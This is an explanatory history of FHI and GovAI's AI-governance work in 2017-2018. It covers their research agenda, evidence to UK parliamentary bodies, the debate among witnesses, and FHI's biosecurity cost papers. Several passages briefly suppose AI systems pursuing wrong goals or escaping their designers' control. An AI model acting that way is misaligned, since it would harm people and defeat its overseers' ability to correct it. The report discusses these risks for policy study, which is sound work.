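- AI politics covers how governments, companies and the public pursue their interests, including through races.
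- Ideal governance covers which institutions people should build if they manage to cooperate.

His December 2017 slides already had the same three-part structure. The agenda also identified four sources of catastrophe: lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, AI systems with the wrong goals, and competition that slowly erodes people's values. Dafoe cited *Racing to the Precipice* when he argued that a race would make the third more likely. He thought researchers should specialise according to their skills and interests, so he gave no advice on which questions to work on first. This made the agenda more useful for introducing newcomers to the field than for planning the group's work.

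Brundage's report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in February 2018. It grew out of a February 2017 workshop on "bad actors and AI", with confirmed participants from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. GovAI and FHI did most of the preparation, though outside co-authors contributed. The report surveys security threats from malicious uses of AI and proposes ways to predict, prevent and limit them. By GovAI's count, more than 50 media outlets covered it.

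Zhang had carried out surveys on AI regulation and risk by the third quarter of 2017. In 2018 she and GovAI collaborated on a $250,000 grant, and in January 2019 she and Dafoe published a report on American attitudes to AI. The report appears to be based on a new survey from 2018, so it probably does not present her 2017 data.

Dafoe, Zhang and Owain Evans had also worked on a survey of AI researchers, led by Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave about a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within a decade, and a 5% chance that the long-run result would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. According to the Future of Humanity Institute (2018), the survey paper was the 16th most discussed academic article of 2017 in any field.

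The forecasts depended heavily on the wording of the question. The survey team asked other respondents when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of this within 50 years. The two questions are logically similar, so such different answers are weak evidence about timing. Dafoe also noted in the agenda that AI experts are not experts in forecasting.

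### From research group to independent centre

In the last quarter of 2017, FHI launched the Governance of AI Program, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors. It would follow current uses of AI in areas such as justice and cybersecurity, but its main subject was future advanced AI. In 2018 the program became the Center for the Governance of AI, still within FHI.

The group grew mainly in paid, full-time work during these years. It had eleven research members in 2016, and Dafoe still described it as "almost a dozen" people in the interview published in May 2018. By the end of 2018 it had five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, and Leung and another recent hire shared project management.

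GovAI left Oxford in 2021. According to *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior role, and the university would not let him hold both posts. GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment. Independence would also reduce its administrative costs, and most of its members already worked elsewhere.

One reader objected that an organisation co-led by a DeepMind employee would have a severe conflict of interest when it studied the regulation of AI companies. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict would withdraw from related decisions, and that it aimed for a board on which neither industry, policy nor academia held a majority. These rules address individual decisions better than the reader's broader worry about which research GovAI might avoid.

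GovAI now has offices in Washington and London, and more than a hundred people a year take part in its full-time fellowships. Garfinkel signed its 2025 annual report as executive director. Dafoe is director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind and sits on GovAI's board, according to the Oxford Martin School's profile *Allan Dafoe*.

Leung helped found and lead GovAI and later became governance lead at OpenAI, according to GovAI's profile *Jade Leung*. She then advised the British prime minister on AI and was chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, a UK government body. She stepped back from both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. Her new roles are vice-chair of the institute, security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce and part-time visiting fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade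 Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

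## What did FHI tell governments about AI and biological risk?

In September 2017 FHI advised the British Parliament to prepare for very capable AI without relying on a forecast of when it would arrive, and to work with other countries to avoid a reckless race to build it. A House of Lords committee used FHI's evidence on recruitment and cybercrime but set aside the prospect of machines as capable as people. On biological risk, FHI researchers proposed including the risk to the public in the price of research. FHI also said its advice had led to a speech by Finland's president.

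### The submission to the House of Lords

The House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on AI on 29 June 2017. In its call for evidence (House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2017), the committee asked for submissions of no more than six pages by 6 September and included questions about regulation and the role of government. Allan Dafoe and Miles Brundage wrote FHI's submission. *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence*, a House of Lords notice from that October, lists FHI among the accepted contributors, alongside Microsoft, IBM and the governments of Canada and Japan.

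Two of FHI's points appear in the committee's final report, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018):

- High salaries in industry, together with better access to data, computing power and talented colleagues, were "a formidable obstacle" to the government and universities in hiring AI experts. FHI suggested learning from finance and law, where the public sector also competes with private employers, and perhaps giving a department special authority to pay more.
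- Criminals could use AI for spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a fraudulent email for one particular target. This normally takes a lot of work, so automating it would let them attack many more people.

The committee presented the idea about pay as advice to universities. FHI may have had a government department in mind, because it mentioned the government first and universities only in brackets.

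*Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a commentary from the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, says FHI's submission was explicit about long-term safety and mentions FHI's offer to help with policy.

Other witnesses thought such concerns were baseless. In *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords*, Wallace (2017) argued for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that there was little or no evidence for "hyperbolic fears" about AI, which he listed as ranging from job destruction, loss of privacy and bias to human extinction and enslavement. Grouping these together weakens the argument, because there was already evidence of bias. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica had reported that software used in American courts wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate for white defendants. Wallace's point is still a fair reminder that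 the case for taking extinction seriously is indirect. Nobody could have comparable evidence about extinction, so the case has to rest on arguments about what future systems could do.

### Brundage at the parliamentary group on AI

On 11 September, Brundage spoke to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI (APPG AI), which has members from both Houses but no formal powers. Lord Clement-Jones chaired both this meeting and the Lords committee. Lord Holmes and the Bishop of Oxford were officers of the group and also sat on the committee, so FHI could reach some of the same people through either body.

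Eight experts gave evidence that evening. Brundage's written statement, about 240 words long, is in APPG AI's *Governance, Social and Organisational Perspective for AI* (2017). It makes these points:

- The government should not dismiss the possibility of substantial job losses in the coming decades, though the pace of AI development was very hard to predict more than a few years ahead.
- It should look more closely at AI in security, where the same technology could help the police detect crime and help criminals automate cyber-attacks.
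- Nobody knew how quickly AI would reach human-level ability, but many experts thought it likely this century. The government should support more research into the safety and governance problems this would bring.
- Britain should make sure that AI developed there benefits humanity widely, and explore cooperation with other countries to avoid "reckless racing".
- All of this would require the government to get better at hiring and keeping AI experts.

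In his speech, Brundage told the group not to base policy on any particular time frame. He also warned that countries racing to build advanced AI might neglect safety standards, with catastrophic results. FHI researchers had modelled this danger mathematically in 2013.

The advice about timing is the most useful part, because some of the other recommendations make sense under almost any forecast. A government with its own AI experts is better prepared whether human-level AI is ten years away or eighty. The advice on racing is much less detailed, as Brundage did not specify which countries should cooperate, what they should agree to or how they could check on each other.

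Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, sat on the same panel and called "singularity-oriented concerns" misplaced. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves so fast that people can no longer predict or control what follows. Bryson argued that intelligence is a physical process that uses time, space and energy. Even in chess, there are more possible games of 35 moves or fewer than atoms in the universe, so no machine can work everything out by computing faster.

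This is a good argument against an all-knowing machine, but it does not rule out one that far surpasses people, who face the same physical limits. Brundage's warning about racing required only that AI become powerful enough for careless development to do great harm, not that there be a singularity. Bryson herself described the design of intelligent systems as a long-term arms race for better insight and planning.

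Bryson was more concerned with responsibility. She argued that because people build AI deliberately, they and their companies should remain liable for what it does. Auditors don't need to understand every connection in a neural network, she said, just as they don't need to examine accountants' brain cells to audit a company's accounts. She warned that reducing liability for systems that companies can't predict would reward bad engineering.

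Stephen Cave, who directed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, disagreed with FHI mainly about the order of work. He sorted the problems by urgency and wanted government to deal with the immediate ones first:

| When | Problems in Cave's list |
|---|---|
| Immediate | Accountability, robustness, security, interpretability, bias, privacy, value alignment |
| Mid-term | Human dignity, jobs, public good, control, dependence, wealth, manipulation |
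| Long-term | Superintelligence, consciousness, personhood |

Cave's order seems sensible if the long-term problems are far away and can be solved quickly once they get close. Brundage's point about uncertainty is a reason not to rely on that. But they disagree less than it appears, because Cave's immediate concerns included value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, which FHI's safety researchers were also working on. Cave also argued that the problems were so connected that work on one would affect the rest, and he proposed a single public body to advise on both AI and data.

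### Bostrom before the Lords committee

Nick Bostrom gave evidence at the first public hearing of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 10 October, just after the quarter ended. The committee asked him about the biggest opportunities and risks of the coming decade. He mentioned basic research, better search engines and advertising, and perhaps self-driving cars. He also mentioned surveillance, including facial recognition in China, and autonomous weapons. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who was co-leading a government review of AI, said that most of his examples were "pretty negative".

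This answer did not include superintelligence, probably because the question was limited to ten years. Bostrom told the committee that AI was strong at recognising patterns but had very limited common sense and did not truly understand language. He said it was an open question how far this would change within ten years. The Entrepreneurs Network later noted that he had not gone into the existential risk from AI as a witness, so FHI's case on that subject depended on its written evidence.

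Michael Wooldridge, head of computer science at Oxford, told the same hearing that general AI was "not in sight". The sociologist Lord Giddens doubted that it was possible at all. He cited John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols, without understanding a word. Bostrom replied that this fitted older AI better than newer AI. In older systems, the symbol for an apple had no connection to apples. A modern system can learn what apples look like from pictures, and a robot can link that knowledge to handling real ones. This answers the complaint that the symbols have no connection to the world, though Searle's supporters would deny that such a connection amounts to understanding.

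### What the Lords did with the evidence

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its report in April 2018, after receiving 223 written submissions and hearing 57 witnesses. In the summary, the committee acknowledged that it had discussed superintelligent machines but concluded that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Unless it stated otherwise, it used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow systems that perform specific tasks because, it said, there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI.

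The support for this claim was weak. The committee cited only Wooldridge's written evidence. At the hearing, Wooldridge had described general AI as the dream of conscious, self-aware machines and admitted that his view was "possibly" provocative. But the committee defined general AI as a machine with all the intellectual capacities of a human, or a convincing simulation of them. A machine could meet that definition without being conscious, so a lack of progress towards consciousness does not show a lack of progress towards general AI.

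The Entrepreneurs Network criticised the Lords for putting the subject aside and urged them to accept FHI's offer of help. It cited the survey of AI researchers that Dafoe had worked on, in which the typical forecast was a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 45 years.

The committee warned of an AI "arms race" in which countries disregard safety and ethics, and recommended a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree on a common ethical framework. This closely resembles Brundage's advice, but the committee attributed the warning to researchers it had met at Cave's centre in Cambridge. The idea was common to both institutions, so there is no way to tell how much FHI contributed.

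The committee was also more modest about Britain's prospects than Brundage, who had written that the country could lead on both the technical and the governance side of AI. The committee called vague talk of leading in AI "unrealistic and unhelpful", given how much the United States and China were spending, and suggested that Britain specialise in ethical AI.

The University of Oxford later claimed more influence than the report supports. *AI*, its case study for the national assessment of university research, describes two of the committee's recommendations as "following" evidence from Bostrom and FHI. These were to expand funding for PhD places in AI and to have funding bodies require researchers to show how others might misuse their work.

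The order of events is right, but the link to the PhD places is weak. The passage the committee quoted from FHI is about pay. The Royal Society had asked for more PhD training, and the government's own review had already recommended at least 200 extra places. The claim about misuse is more plausible, because the committee discussed FHI's example of spear phishing in the same part of its report and elsewhere cited the study of malicious AI that Brundage had led. But the committee had also heard from the Cambridge researchers, who suggested that about 1% of AI research was too dangerous to publish.

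The University of Oxford made a similar claim about the APPG AI. In its report on a meeting of 30 October 2017, the group quoted Dafoe's view that AI was both a national and an international issue, then recommended studying how other countries handled AI. The quotation shows that the group listened to Dafoe, but the recommendation was uncontroversial.

Bostrom also spoke on 5 July to the G30, a group of senior figures in finance and central banking. Anders Sandberg attended a workshop on autonomous systems at a Ministry of Defence think tank that quarter.

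### A meeting from the following year

Bostrom also spoke in the House of Commons at a meeting on how to make AI safe for humans, but this was almost certainly on 19 July 2018, not in the third quarter of 2017. The organisers give the year as 2017 in the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*. However, CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, gives the day as Thursday 19 July, which fits 2018 and not 2017. Bryson, who was also on the panel, posted her speech in July 2018, and it mentions a report published that February.

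Bostrom was much more direct there than he had been with the Lords. He argued that general AI could emerge within a few decades, and described three challenges for policymakers:

- People need a way to keep very powerful systems doing what their designers intended. If they fail, Bostrom thought it virtually certain that the systems would eventually harm humanity.
- Countries need to coordinate, because people have a long record of using new technology to fight and oppress each other.
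- People might mistreat AI systems. Many people think that even mice deserve some moral concern, but nobody had criteria for deciding when a digital mind would.

Edward Felten, a former technology adviser to President Obama, expected AI to remain a collection of narrow systems that improved steadily. He thought people were more likely to lose control because they had built systems too complicated to understand than because machines had seized it. He also worried more about people using AI to attack or oppress each other than about machines attacking or oppressing them.

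Bryson published her speech along with her objections to Bostrom's talk. He had used AlphaGo as an example of explosive progress, but she replied that progress in Go had been linear. Brundage had shown graphs of this in his talks. People were surprised only because they had ignored the trend until a machine beat the best human players. Her correction undermines Bostrom's example, though it suggests that steady progress can still catch governments unprepared.

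She also objected to Bostrom's claim that people had taken AI safety seriously for only about five years. Engineers had worked on the safety of critical software for decades, and her own doctoral research was part of that work. Bostrom was overlooking relevant expertise. But earlier engineers had not needed to solve the problem he had in mind, which was how to control a system more capable than its operators.

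### Three papers on biological risk

FHI aimed its work on biological risk that quarter at funders and health officials. Piers Millett was reviewing British plans to strengthen the reporting of biological threats, and had begun collaborating on managing dangerous information in biotechnology. He and Andrew Snyder-Beattie wrote two of the three *Health Security* papers, and Snyder-Beattie wrote the third with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Sebastian Farquhar.

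The paper by Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie is about research that could endanger the public, such as experiments that make a flu virus spread more easily. Supporters think this work helps the world prepare for pandemics, while critics fear it could start one. The risks are easier to express in numbers than the scientific benefits, so the two are hard to compare directly. The paper proposed converting the risk into a price and adding it to the cost of the project. Economists call such a cost, which falls on people outside the project, an externality.

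Suppose a laboratory asks for $1 million for an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a pandemic that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million, so the full cost is $2 million. A funder might then prefer a safe project with similar scientific value that costs $1.5 million. But the laboratory could spend $200,000 on precautions that make an accident ten times less likely. The expected damage would fall to $100,000 and the full cost to $1.3 million, making the experiment cheaper than the safe project.

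The price could come from an official risk assessment or from compulsory liability insurance. Either way, scientists would still judge each project's scientific value, and laboratories would have a financial reason to become safer.

The main difficulty is that the price is accurate only if the estimate of risk is. If the chance of a pandemic in this example were one in 10,000, the charge would be $100 million and the experiment would never happen. Insurance does not solve this, because no insurer could pay a $1 trillion claim. An insurer that expects to go bankrupt before paying in full has little reason to charge for the worst outcomes, which matter most here. Laboratories might also move to countries without the charge.

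In "Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity", Millett and Snyder-Beattie compared the value of preventing human extinction with that of preventing smaller biological disasters. They estimated the probability of extinction from an informal survey of experts, figures on laboratory accidents, and extrapolations from past wars and terrorist attacks. Although the results differed by several orders of magnitude, Millett and Snyder-Beattie concluded that reducing the risk of extinction could be the more cost-effective choice, even with conservative estimates.

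The reason is the number of future lives. Imagine a programme that costs $100 billion and lowers the chance of extinction this century from 1% to 0.99%, a reduction of one in 10,000. The results depend heavily on who counts:

| Who counts | Expected benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive now | 800,000 lives | $125,000 per life |
| 10 billion people at a time for a million years | 1 trillion years of life | $0.10 per year of life |

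If the risk were 10,000 times lower and the programme still removed 1% of it, the cost would rise to $1.25 billion per life saved among people alive now. If future generations are included, the cost would be $1,000 per year of life, still much less than rich countries often pay for medical treatment. The conclusion therefore holds even if the estimated probability is far too high, but only if future people count fully and would otherwise exist in such large numbers. It also depends on the programme working, and there is little evidence about how much any policy would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

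Their shorter paper, "Human Agency and Global Catastrophic Biorisks", argues that the worst biological disasters of the coming century are more likely to come from people than from nature. Natural pandemics have killed a large share of some populations, but evolution doesn't select for a disease that kills everyone. A person designing a weapon could combine dangerous traits and look for ways around medical defences. Past pandemics are therefore a poor guide to the worst cases, and with so little data, any estimate of how likely those cases are is speculative.

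### Finland's president at the United Nations

According to the Future of Humanity Institute, President Sauli Niinistö told the UN General Assembly that international efforts to reduce biological risks were important. FHI linked the speech to its own advice but did not say who gave the advice or which part of the speech came from it.

Earlier in 2017, several FHI researchers had contributed to *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, a report supported by Finland's foreign ministry. It recommended, among other things, that countries plan together for a severe engineered pandemic. Finnish officials therefore knew FHI's views and could have passed them to the president's staff.

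However, Finland had chaired the steering group of the Global Health Security Agenda, an international partnership against infectious disease, in 2015, so its president had reason to raise biological risks without advice from Oxford. A call for international cooperation is also too general to trace to one adviser. A specific FHI proposal in the speech, or confirmation from someone who helped write it, would be much better evidence.
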